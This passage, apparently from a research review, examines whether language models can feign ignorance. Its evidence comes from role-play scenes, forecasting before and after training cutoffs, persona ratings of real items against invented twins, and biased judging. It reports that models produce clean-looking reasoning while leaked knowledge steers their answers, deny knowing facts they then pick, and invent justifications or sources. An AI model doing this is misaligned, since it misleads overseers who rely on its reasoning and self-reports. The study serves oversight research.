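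For some models, this success depended on the prompt's layout. In another version of the scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 5.5 scored close to zero. When Zhang changed the system prompt, character description, scene layout and question together, their scores rose to 21 and 13 points. The other four proprietary models stayed at 1 point or below. The open-weight Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout changed.

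Zhang's hidden fact was also easy to isolate because it was the location of one object, written in the prompt beside a record of what the character could hear. A judge's knowledge of chemistry comes with no such record. Zhang tested the proprietary models only on what was said, so we don't know whether they would have kept the fact out of their search choices.

Removing the fact from the prompt was the reliable fix for the open-weight models. When Zhang replaced each inaccessible event with what the character could still observe, net use of the inaccessible events fell from 61 points to zero, and the models still used the information they were allowed to use. This is the role-play equivalent of hiding the story from a debate judge, and it has the same limit.

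### Reasons that fit an answer already favoured

A judge's stated reasons may not reveal leakage, because the judge may write them to support an answer it already prefers. Suppose a judge that knows chemistry reads a chemistry debate. The correct debater's claims agree with what the judge knows, so they seem more plausible, and the judge writes that this debater gave more specific evidence. That evidence is in the transcript, so the judge has followed a rule against outside knowledge, but a layperson might have found the other debater's evidence just as specific.

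The evidence that withheld knowledge still affects a model's verdict is indirect. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers asked a Claude model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, then filled in its reply with a random word. When they asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. They then repeated the experiment, but added the model's internal representation of the word to its activations while it read the sentence. Opus 4.1 became less likely to call the word an accident, and in the published examples it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the representation after the reply did not have a similar effect.

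The model used a preference that the researchers had inserted to explain an answer it had not chosen. A judge with a stored preference for one debater could do the same, although the model in this experiment was not pretending to be ignorant.

Extended reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. Zhang turned it on in seven open-weight models and found no change in how often they used speech in a language the character didn't understand. For speech out of earshot, net use fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because one model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", but still had the character say where the wallet was.

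When a model's reasoning openly uses knowledge it was told to ignore, a reader can see the contradiction. Often the reasoning shows no sign of that knowledge, though it may still affect the verdict. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found in forecasting experiments that models kept an advantage from withheld knowledge even when their reasoning appeared to respect the cutoff.

### People who pretend not to know

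People are better at pretending than most of these models, but they make mistakes too. *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation* (*Psychological Science*) reports two experiments in which 1,001 English-speaking adults saw the solution to a game, either the ship locations in Battleship or the hidden word in Hangman, and then tried to play as if they hadn't.

People pretending ignorance in a guessing game needed about as many guesses as real players. They also reproduced subtler patterns, such as the effect of uncertainty on decision time. Other people could not tell the pretenders from the real players, but statistical analysis and computational modelling of their decisions showed traces of overacting. The researchers think people rely on a simplified model of their own minds and act out what they believe ignorance looks like.

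Battleship is an easier test than judging a debate, because the pretender has to ignore only one piece of information and can easily imagine playing without it. The study also shows that averages can mislead. The pretenders made as many guesses overall as players who lacked the information, but some of their individual decisions showed that they were pretending. A model judge could likewise be as accurate as real laypeople while getting different questions right.

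### Overacting

Overacting is the opposite error to leakage. A judge that overacts makes mistakes a real novice wouldn't, either because it ignores knowledge the novice has or because it avoids the correct answer.

In Holtzman and West's experiment, models told to avoid every association with a secret steered their stories away from it. The reader was then right less than half the time with all five models, although DeepSeek's result was close enough to 50% to be chance. The stories were less like the secret than stories written with a different secret in mind. Opus 4.6, hiding "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway.

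Sonnet 4.6 wrote 15 stories that were each meant to hide a secret word, and it set at least ten of them in a lighthouse. It set the one story whose secret word was "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. A person who had never been given the word would have had no reason to avoid it.

Models also fail to answer questions they were allowed to answer. Takashiro and colleagues tested a prompt with five worked examples and no fine-tuning. With it, the smaller Llama 2 model correctly replied "forgot" to 90% of the questions about authors that it was supposed to forget, but it answered only 25% of the permitted ones. On general knowledge, the figures were 96% and 7%, and the larger Llama 2 model answered 2% of the permitted questions. Testing only the questions a model was supposed to forget would make this prompt look successful.

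Zhang saw the same thing when each model first rewrote the scene to include only what the character could perceive, then answered from that version. Across six models, use of permitted speech fell by 29 points in scenes involving foreign languages, and use of permitted private messages fell by 41. In its rewrites, Qwen3.8-27B wrote only that someone had said something in Japanese, even when the character spoke Japanese, so its use of permitted speech in those scenes dropped from 86% to zero.

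None of these experiments compared a model with real novices, who know a good deal and can follow an argument. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' experiments had not read the stories, yet debate usually led them to the right answer. A model that plays a layperson as easily confused might reject an argument that would have convinced those judges, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that debate does not help non-experts.

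## Forecasting tests of pretended against real ignorance

The best test of whether a model can pretend not to know something would compare it with a copy of itself that really doesn't know. No such copy exists for chemistry, because every capable model has learned some, but something close to one exists for news. A model's training data ends at some date, its *training cutoff*, and the model can't know how later events turned out. An experimenter can therefore ask the same model to forecast events from before its cutoff, with an instruction to ignore what it knows about them, and events from after it. The model's weights and reasoning ability are the same in both cases, and the outcomes are public. If the instruction works, the model should forecast both sets of events about equally well.

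A reliable instruction to act ignorant would also let forecasting researchers test models on past events the models already know about. Testing on future events means waiting months or years for the answers, and the newest models have the latest cutoffs, so very few past events are new to them.

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives, *p*, and the outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

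Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who always put about 67% on the correct side would score 0.11, and one who always put about 51% there would score 0.24.

### Nine models, before and after their cutoffs

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues compared pretended with real ignorance by giving nine models yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. The models had training cutoffs between April 2024 and January 2025. 201 of the questions had settled before the earliest cutoff, so the answers were probably in every model's training data. Another 276 had settled after the latest cutoff, so their answers could not have been in any model's training data.

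Each model answered under four conditions. It either gave its probability directly or reasoned step by step first, and it either had no cutoff instruction or had one that limited it to knowledge from before January 1, 2023, when none of the questions had settled. The researchers ran every question three times in each condition and averaged the probabilities. They measured the failure of the instruction as a gap:

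gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions

If the instruction worked, the gap would be close to zero. A positive gap means the models did better on the questions whose answers they were supposed to ignore.

All nine models forecast the earlier events less accurately with the instruction than without it, and on average it closed 48% of the gap. The remaining 52% is a share of a difference between averages, so it doesn't show on how many questions the models used forbidden knowledge. A few complete recalls or a slight influence on many questions could produce the same figure.

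The effect also varied widely by subject. On business questions, the instruction closed 91% of the gap, leaving a gap of 0.010. On politics and geopolitics, it closed 33%, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues suspect that models learn heavily reported events, such as elections, more deeply, and that this knowledge is harder to suppress. This fits Rana's finding that a ban on a word fails more often when the model strongly favours that word.

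Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped once the instruction was in place. Three of the nine, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, count as reasoning models in the study. They had larger gaps than the others:

| Gap with the cutoff instruction | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary models | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 |

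The reasoning models forecast the later events well, and their gap was larger because they did even better on the events they were supposed to ignore. Gao and colleagues had found that reasoning models were much better at following a cutoff on questions with a hidden cause, so doing well on that test doesn't guarantee a smaller gap here.

### Clean reasoning with leaked answers

The written reasoning showed almost no sign of the problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' reasoning on the earlier questions for contradictions and for any mention of something that became known after the cutoff date. With the instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning models' traces contained no such mention and 99.4% were logically consistent, compared with 98.2% and 96.7% for the other models. Human annotators who checked 36 traces agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time. An experimenter who judged the instruction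 by the traces would have concluded that it worked and rated the models with the largest gaps as the most obedient.

The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards both rule-following reasoning and correct answers, so a model that already has the answer learns to write acceptable reasoning that leads to it. They did not test this, and with three models in one group and six in the other, some other difference between the groups could be responsible.

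The researchers' individual examples are less convincing than their averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024, on the grounds that such ceasefires are rare. The researchers believe the model was rationalising an outcome it knew, but a well-informed person in January 2023 could have written the same thing. As an example of real ignorance, they give the same model's 45% forecast for a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by January 1, 2025. Its reasoning cited a news report from November 2024, which the instruction ruled out. The deadline also fell before or around the model's listed cutoff of January 2025, so the model may have known the outcome.

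*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a more detailed check that splits a model's reasons into individual claims and dates each one. This would catch more open violations, such as the report from November 2024, but it still covers only what the model writes down.

### Were the later questions harder?

The gap is evidence of leakage only if both sets of questions are equally difficult. If 2025 was a more surprising year than 2023, models would do worse on the later questions without any leakage. Someone who really knew nothing of events after January 1, 2023 would also probably find it easier to forecast the end of that year than the middle of 2025, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly might still show a positive gap.

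Li and colleagues' strongest answer to the objection uses questions that settled in the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. If these questions were simply hard, both models should have struggled, but DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek is not generally the better forecaster, since it scored 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21 on questions that neither could know. Because both models faced identical questions, neither a surprising year nor a longer horizon can explain the difference.

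In a quarter-by-quarter plot, GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek's by about 0.17 at its cutoff in January 2025. If the world had become harder to predict, both models should have worsened at the same time.

Finally, they compared the models with people, using the predictions that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks after each question opened.

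| Average Brier score | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | 0.232 | 0.243 |
| Models | 0.11 | 0.24 |

People found the two sets about equally hard, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. The models' 0.11 gap appears to come from the condition without a cutoff instruction, so it measures how much they benefit from knowing the answers when they haven't been told to ignore them. With the instruction, the gaps are 0.064 to 0.097, and even the smallest is nearly six times the human difference. Both human scores are also so close to 0.25 that they are little guide to how hard the questions would be for a good forecaster. People also forecast from the day each question opened, so their scores don't account for the difficulty of looking further ahead from 2023.

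Some details of the paper are inconsistent. It gives the number of questions as both 470 and 477. In an introductory illustration, the instruction moves the score only from 0.11 to 0.13, compared with 0.26 for real ignorance, which would close about an eighth of the gap instead of half. The paper also gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as both December 2024 and January 2025. If the earlier date is right, some of the questions in the two-model comparison may have settled after DeepSeek's training ended, which would make its advantage an underestimate. Those questions also seem to fall between the main sets of earlier and later questions, and the paper doesn't say how many there were.

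A later study, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), gives the objection more weight. It tested five leading models only on questions that settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Zhang and Stadie then split each model's questions into an older and a newer half. Four of the five models did better on the older half, by up to 0.061, measured as an improvement on a crowd's Brier score. Researchers usually take this pattern as a sign of leakage, but Zhang and Stadie attribute it to *recency*, meaning that a model legitimately has more information about the period close to its cutoff and its background knowledge becomes stale after that. Their 0.061 is almost as large as the 0.064 that remained for the ordinary models in the Metaculus study, although the two scores are not on quite the same scale.

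They also prove that scores from before and after a cutoff can't separate leakage from recency, no matter how many questions an experimenter adds. Separating them requires an outside reference, such as a known cutoff or a comparable model that could not have learned the answers. With a known cutoff, ordinary knowledge should fade gradually around that date while memorised outcomes stop there, so a sudden jump points to leakage. The quarterly jumps and the two-model comparison are informal versions of these methods, so they are better evidence than the headline 52%.

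A jump can overstate how much a model benefits from having seen the outcomes, though. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, with the outcomes removed from the second copy's documents. At the artificial cutoff, the first copy showed a jump of 0.052 and the second a jump of 0.012. But the first copy's actual benefit, measured question by question, averaged only 0.024. Most of the outcomes in its documents were "no", so it learned to lean towards "no" in general, which hurt it on later questions and widened the jump. Even halved, the jumps of 0.13 and 0.17 in the Metaculus study would be substantial.

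Leakage on that scale may not be typical of newer models. Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with controls that should show no jump at the same dates. None of the four had a significant jump at its own cutoff, though the test could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. GPT-5.5 did show a jump of 0.078 in a separate comparison with forecasts that related models had made in real time.

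### How little recall is enough

The same study helps explain how an answer can leak without leaving a trace in the reasoning. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome, where *w* is the share of the distance to the outcome that the model moves:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, and since the Brier score squares the error, the improvement is:

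improvement = honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model would honestly give an event 50%, but a faint memory moves it halfway to certainty, to 75%. If the event happened, its score falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, which is three quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would give. The model doesn't have to recall anything specific. It may only find one outcome somewhat more plausible and give ordinary reasons for it.

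The formula roughly matched the trained copies, except that it overstated the benefit on the hardest questions. It also assumes that leaked knowledge always leads toward the correct answer, but a half-remembered fact might not.

### Counting leaked answers one at a time

Leakage can also be measured without comparing earlier and later events. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) first asked a model a question without restriction to check whether it had memorised the answer. If it had, they asked again and told it to imagine an earlier date. The new answer counted as leaked if it matched what became known only after that date. The leakage rate is the share of these second answers that leaked, so a model can't pass just because it never learned a fact.

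In one task, the model had to predict the share price of a large technology company a year ahead, and a prediction within 3% of the real price counted as leaked. In another, it had to answer as if it were one week, one month or one year before an unforeseeable event, such as the grounding of the cruise ship Costa Concordia, and give the event's exact date. The only acceptable response was to decline. The table shows the leakage rates for share prices and for events one week ahead.

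| Task and model | Earlier date only | Also told not to use later information | Earlier date, then asked to check its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices: GPT-4o | 86.6% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Share prices: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 43.9% | 26.0% |
| Share prices: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Event dates: GPT-4o | 67.3% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| Event dates: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
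| Event dates: Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 97.7% | 20.0% |

No prompt worked in every test. An explicit ban reduced GPT-4o's leakage on share prices from 87% to 7%, but did not reduce Gemini's on event dates. When the models had to list notable research papers published before a certain date, 77% to 86% of the answers leaked despite the ban. With the ban, GPT-4o leaked an event's date less often from further ahead, with rates of 38% from a week before, 9.5% from a month before and 3.5% from a year before.

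The 7% for GPT-4o is less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' price predictions and human analysts', to catch models that avoid leakage by giving useless answers. GPT-4o's average distance rose from 72 dollars without the ban to 491 dollars with it. The sample answer in the prompt was 143.16, so many of its predictions must have been absurd. A forecaster who didn't know next year's price would start from this year's. GPT-4o avoided the real price, as Holtzman and West's writers avoided their secrets, and a measure of leakage alone would have counted this as success.

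The measure can also err in both directions. It counts an honest prediction as leaked if it happens to land within 3% of the real price, but doesn't count a prediction that memory has pulled halfway to that price. The three models in the table are old, so their rates probably don't describe current models.

### Memorised economic figures

Economists face the same problem when they ask a model to "forecast" the past. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o to predict whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, which it does about half the time, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before that date and 98.0% of those after it. For quarters after its real training cutoff in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time, but there were only about five of these, so that figure is a poor estimate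 of its forecasting skill. Nobody forecasts growth with 98% accuracy, so that result alone suggests the model was still using what it knew about the years after 2010.

Some researchers argue that no prompt can reveal how a model would have forecast without its later knowledge. If a model told to ignore that knowledge forecasts well, it may be skilful or it may remember what happened. If it forecasts badly, it may really be setting the knowledge aside or only imitating a worse forecaster. This is right about a single forecast, but an outside comparison over many forecasts can still show that the instruction failed, as the jumps at the models' knowledge cutoffs do.

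The same doubt applies to training a model to forget, because its answers can't show whether it has lost the knowledge or learned to hide it. *TEMPO* (2026) avoids this problem by treating leakage as the use of knowledge, not its storage, and uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose only evidence from before a given date. Outputs alone would still not show whether an outcome stored in the model had influenced which of the permitted evidence it chose.

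Hiding names doesn't solve the problem either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed company names, numbers, places and dates from the opening remarks of earnings calls and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It recognised every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, along with the correct quarter and year, from a few paragraphs about order backlogs and retail sales.

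In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest separation of what a model claims from what it chooses. They collected 2,226 dated US figures from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For each figure, the model chose from a list of possible values, usually four. Every value appeared twice, once with the claim "I already know the outcome" and once as a prediction of something unknown, so a single choice gave both an answer and a claim. They then asked again with a sentence telling the model to assume it was the end of the previous month. To stop models from scoring well by repeating last month's value, they measured accuracy only on figures where that value was wrong, which put chance at about 27%.

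| Model | Claims to know the outcome, without and with the date | Correct answers, without and with the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39%, then 1% | 76%, then 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63%, then 0% | 41%, then 41% |
| GPT-4o | 33%, then 4% | 43%, then 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37%, then 46% | 44%, then 43% |

Three of the models almost stopped claiming to know the answers, but none of them became noticeably less accurate. Asked to predict Intel's closing price for January 2021 as if it were the end of December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing it but chose the correct figure, 55.51. With the date in the prompt, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time on figures from the period it knew about and 39% of the time on later ones, which it really didn't know.

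These questions are directly about the withheld fact, and cutoff instructions had done fairly well on direct questions in Gao and colleagues' tests. The answer format may explain the difference. The instruction implies a specific answer to a yes-or-no question, but it doesn't indicate what price an uninformed person would pick, so a model trying to comply can only change its claim.

The figures also show that published cutoffs can be unreliable. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) points out that other models sometimes have information about events after their stated cutoffs. Either error would tend to shrink the gap between earlier and later questions, because some outcomes would be mislabeled as known or unknown.

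### From forecasters to judges

A judge in an oversight experiment also chooses between listed answers, and telling it that it knows no chemistry doesn't indicate which answer a novice would choose. The most relevant warning from the forecasting work is therefore that a model's claim of ignorance can be almost completely unrelated to the answer it chooses.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues identify at-risk tasks by asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened later. Knowing about the 2008 crisis wouldn't change a count of the words in a 2007 article about housing. It would change a rating of how optimistic the article should make a reader, because a model that has learned about the crisis reads the article differently, even though the text contains nothing from after 2007. The same problem arises when the reader of a debate transcript knows the subject. That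 knowledge wouldn't change whether a quotation matches the source, but it would change which debater's explanation seems more plausible.

The size of the effect in forecasting doesn't carry over to debate, because the forecasters had no debaters to listen to. A judge who reads a good debate may reach the correct answer from the arguments alone, which would leave less for memory to change. But the honest debater may also state the very fact the judge was trying to ignore. Forecasting systems that search the web have a related problem. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that search results restricted to earlier dates still contain later information and raise scores substantially. A correct forecast from such a system can come from the supplied text or from memory. Separating the two is harder in a debate, where the text is meant to inform the judge.

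Any small influence on the judge also shifts its probability, but its verdict changes only if the influence is large enough to switch its answer. Slight leakage might make no difference after a one-sided debate but decide a close one, so nobody can convert a 52% gap in Brier scores into a number of wrongly credited verdicts.

The instruction worked best on business questions and worst on heavily reported political events. This variation is a concern for judges in particular, because basic chemistry appears in far more text than most news does and so may be at least as hard to suppress. However, no forecasting experiment tested such settled knowledge. The experiments also covered only instructions about dates, not instructions to act as a layperson.

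Forecasting researchers can avoid asking a model to feign ignorance by dropping questions whose answers it might know. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes a question for any model whose training ended after the question opened. This still requires care, because *OracleProto* (2026) warns that the wording of a question can give away its outcome and that news of a result sometimes appears before its official date. Experimenters can test a judge on recent events in the same way, but those who want a lay judge for chemistry have no equivalent set of questions.

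## Ratings of things the model was told it does not know

In a forecasting experiment, unusually accurate forecasts can reveal that a model used knowledge it was told it doesn't have, because the outcomes eventually become known. Many judging tasks can't be checked this way. If a market researcher has a model play a shopper and rate a skin cream from 1 to 7, no rating is correct. The researcher could ask the shopper whether she has heard of the cream, but the same model would answer that question too. A debate judge faces a similar task when it decides how plausible a claim sounds.

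### Real items and invented twins

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison that needs no correct answer. A model answered a survey while playing *personas*, which are descriptions of people. Each persona rated real but obscure items and a *fabricated twin* of each, an invented name that resembles the real one. The supplement psyllium husk, for example, had the twin "Psyllyer humb". A model can't have learned facts about something that doesn't exist, so the twin's rating shows how the persona treats an unfamiliar name of that kind.

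contrast = rating of the real item − rating of its twin

If the persona knew nothing about either item and the two names sounded equally plausible, the contrast would average zero.

The items came from six areas: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. Reference works such as Wikipedia, along with regulatory and news sources, recorded something clearly good or bad about each real item. To make the twins, Lee and colleagues used a language model from a different family than those under test and a program that generates word-like strings. They then asked the models they planned to test whether they recognised each candidate, and discarded it if any did.

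This removed 697 of the 1,158 candidates. At least one model had claimed to know each of these invented names, perhaps because it took them for misspellings of real ones. A model can therefore be wrong when it claims to know something, as well as when it claims not to. In the end, 178 real items had a usable twin, 88 with a favourable record and 90 with an unfavourable one.

Each area had three low-knowledge personas with different jobs, education and interests. A persona described this way may still have heard of a particular item, and when asked, these personas claimed to recognise 14.3% of the favourable real items and 4.9% of the unfavourable ones. Lee and colleagues therefore established ignorance of each item in three ways. In two, they asked the persona whether it knew the item, either before or after it gave a rating, and kept only the trials where it said no. In the third, their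 main condition, they added a sentence to the description stating that the person had never heard of the item.

They ran all three on five *endpoints* (models that a company serves over the internet): GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Flash-Lite from Google. The experiment had 145,560 trials, each with a rating from 1 to 7. For comparison, some trials used an expert persona that was free to use its knowledge, and others used no persona.

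### Denying an item and still rating it higher

In a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Lee and colleagues told personas that they had never heard of an item and then asked whether they knew it. They asked each model 96 such questions about 24 real items, and neither model ever claimed to know one.

The ratings did not match the answers. With the same sentence in the description, personas rated the favourable real items 0.324 points above their twins on average (95% interval 0.243 to 0.407). Lee and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the items, because repeated ratings of one item tend to agree and so aren't independent evidence. The contrast was positive at every endpoint, from 0.188 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.407 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Personas rated 72 of the 88 items above their twins, and the average contrast was still 0.229 without the ten items that had the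 largest contrasts, so the result did not depend on a few unusual items.

The contrast was larger for items the persona itself denied knowing, at 0.391 when the question came before the rating and 0.467 when it came after. These trials are the most direct evidence of a mismatch, because the persona denied knowing an item and rated it higher in the same trial. The contrast was smaller when the denial came first, which fits Asai and colleagues' finding that restating a cutoff helps a model respect it, but the intervals overlap.

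A third of a point is small compared with the effect of openly using the knowledge. Expert personas rated favourable items 5.3 to 5.7 on average, depending on the endpoint, and unfavourable ones 2.0 to 2.5. When the question came after the rating, low-knowledge personas gave the real favourable items an average of 3.89 and their twins 3.37, while experts gave the real items 5.51. The low-knowledge personas' average for the real items was therefore about a quarter of the way from their average for the twins to the experts' average, though these averages include trials where a persona admitted knowing the item.

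In Zhang's role-play scenes, the leading models almost never had a character repeat a fact the character shouldn't know. A rating is harder to check for such knowledge, because it can shift by a third of a point without the model mentioning any fact.

### An average that hides opposite effects

Personas who had "never heard" of the unfavourable items rated them only 0.077 points above their twins, with an interval from −0.057 to 0.204. The interval includes zero, but the average combines two groups of items whose contrasts have opposite signs, so this result doesn't show that only good reputations leak.

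For household chemicals and food additives, the rating question is directly about the recorded fact. For example, one question is how safe a product is to use around the home, and the record on an unfavourable item describes a hazard. Personas rated these unfavourable items 0.359 points *below* their twins. For brands and civic organisations, the question is less direct, such as how likely the person is to buy from a company. Personas rated these unfavourable items 0.438 points *above* their twins, since a company with a bad record still seems a more likely place to shop than a name that belongs to no company.

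Lee and colleagues explain this with two influences on a rating. A real item may benefit from *familiarity*, because its name seems to belong to something that exists. The *content* of what the model knows about it may then raise the rating if the record is good and lower it if the record is bad. If familiarity adds the same amount, *F*, to every real item, and content adds or subtracts the same amount, *S*, then:

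favourable contrast = F + S

unfavourable contrast = F − S

Adding the two equations and halving the result gives *F*, and subtracting them and halving gives *S*:

F = (favourable contrast + unfavourable contrast) / 2

S = (favourable contrast − unfavourable contrast) / 2

For household chemicals, the favourable contrast was 0.285 and the unfavourable one was −0.565:

F = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140

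S = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = 0.425

Content matters much more than familiarity here, as it should when the question asks about the recorded hazard itself. For brands, the same calculation gives 0.568 for familiarity and −0.063 for content. The table lists the areas by how directly the question asks about the recorded fact, most direct first.

| Area | Favourable contrast | Unfavourable contrast | Familiarity (F) | Content (S) |
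|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | 0.425 |
| Food additives | 0.505 | −0.153 | 0.176 | 0.329 |
| Skincare | 0.315 | 0.162 | 0.238 | 0.077 |
| Supplements | 0.328 | 0.184 | 0.256 | 0.072 |
| Brands | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.148 | −0.096 |

The negative *F* for household chemicals could come from the formula's assumption that good and bad facts have equal force. If familiarity had no effect, and a known hazard lowered a safety rating by 0.565 while a good record raised it by 0.285, the formula would still give −0.140. A negative *F* therefore need not mean that personas trust a chemical less because its name is familiar. The opposite signs of the unfavourable contrasts come straight from the ratings, so they don't depend on the equal-force assumption.

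The cause of the reversal is uncertain because Lee and colleagues divided the areas by question type only after they saw the near-zero average, and because question type changes along with item type. They advise researchers who survey simulated people to add twins to the questionnaire and to examine the contrast separately for each question type. An experimenter could adapt this check to a debate judge by inventing the subject of the debate.

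### What the twins leave open

The main weakness is that Lee and colleagues did not collect ratings from people who had never heard of these items. Such people might also trust psyllium husk more than "Psyllyer humb", if only because "husk" is an English word. Part of the contrast may therefore come from a sensible inference that a real novice would also make. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) compared models with people, using more than 70,000 responses from the American part of the World Values Survey. They found that detailed personas did not clearly bring two open models closer to the real respondents, and often made the match worse. Their study does not measure how much of the mismatch comes from leaked knowledge.

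The twins also don't match the real items perfectly. Lee and colleagues tested how well the number of tokens in a name separated real names from invented ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They aimed for a score below 0.60 but got 0.602 with OpenAI's tokenizer and 0.646 with Google's. Those scores are for the whole collection of names, not the 178 pairs they used.

The invented names also carried hints about the items they imitated. With no persona in the prompt, the models rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.791 points higher than those of unfavourable ones. Research on model internals has the same problem. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) looks for an activation pattern that marks a name as familiar, and warns that the pattern may partly reflect the form of the name.

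The screening may also have widened the contrast. Lee and colleagues kept only twins that none of the test models claimed to recognise, so they may have selected the names that seemed least familiar to those models. Using other models for the screening would have avoided this. However, when they sorted the twins into four groups by how real they seemed, the contrast was positive in every group, ranging from 0.290 to 0.699, so the result did not depend on the least convincing twins.

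All of them work for Dalpha, which builds custom AI agents for businesses, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dalpa Founders Named to Forbes "30 Under 30 Asia" List*. They declare no competing interests, and the result doesn't obviously favour the company. Independent researchers would still need to repeat the experiment, ideally with human novices, several twins per item and models from other companies.

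### Rating an argument by its conclusion

A debate judge has to rate arguments as well as items, and its opinion of a conclusion can affect how it rates the argument. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested whether models can judge how persuasive an argument is regardless of whether they agree with it. They built two datasets. ConvinceQA has 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, which are matters of opinion, misinformation or harmful statements. RevealQA has 2,947 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the social group they name.

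To separate belief from argument quality, the researchers kept the argument the same and reversed the claim. Neither "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" nor "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" gives any reasons or evidence, and human raters gave each sentence 1 out of 7 for persuasiveness. In the published example, a model gave the false sentence 1 and the true one 6, and praised the true one for its "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus".

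All 15 models had this bias. For harmful claims under one of the prompts, the reversed version scored higher by an average of 0.78 points with Qwen3-4B, 1.57 with GPT-4o Mini and 2.56 with Aya Expanse 8B. The largest gap in any condition was about 3.4 points. A one-sentence assertion that a model believed could also outscore a well-made argument for the other side.

Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation. Telling the model to keep its judgement independent of its views made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

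Zahraei and colleagues examined the written reasons eight models gave when they rated a bare assertion at least 5 out of 7. In 88% of these cases, the model acknowledged that the argument lacked evidence. One model wrote that a sentence "lacks supporting evidence or elaboration" but rated it 6 because it stated a generally accepted truth. In another 11%, the model credited the argument with a vague scientific consensus that the argument never mentioned, and in 1% it invented specific sources. These percentages cover only inflated scores, so they don't show how often judges inflate scores.

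The human raters' scores and an experiment with an invented person are both evidence against the objection that a true claim really is more persuasive, at least to a reader who knows it is true. Zahraei and colleagues trained OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 documents praising a Dr. Soriel Anvik, who doesn't exist. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" then rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the reverse effect. Since there are no facts about Anvik, the truth of the claims cannot explain these changes.

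The individual examples are probably less reliable than the averages, which moved by 1.0 to 1.7 points. For instance, before the critical training, the model rated the bare statement "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" 7 out of 7, although that statement offers no more support than the one about his honesty.

RevealQA shows the same mismatch between claims and ratings that Lee and colleagues found in their personas. GPT-4o Mini declined to say whether atheists or Jews are more moral, but when asked to rate the persuasiveness of two bare sentences, it gave "Atheists are moral" a 5 and "Jews are moral" a 2.

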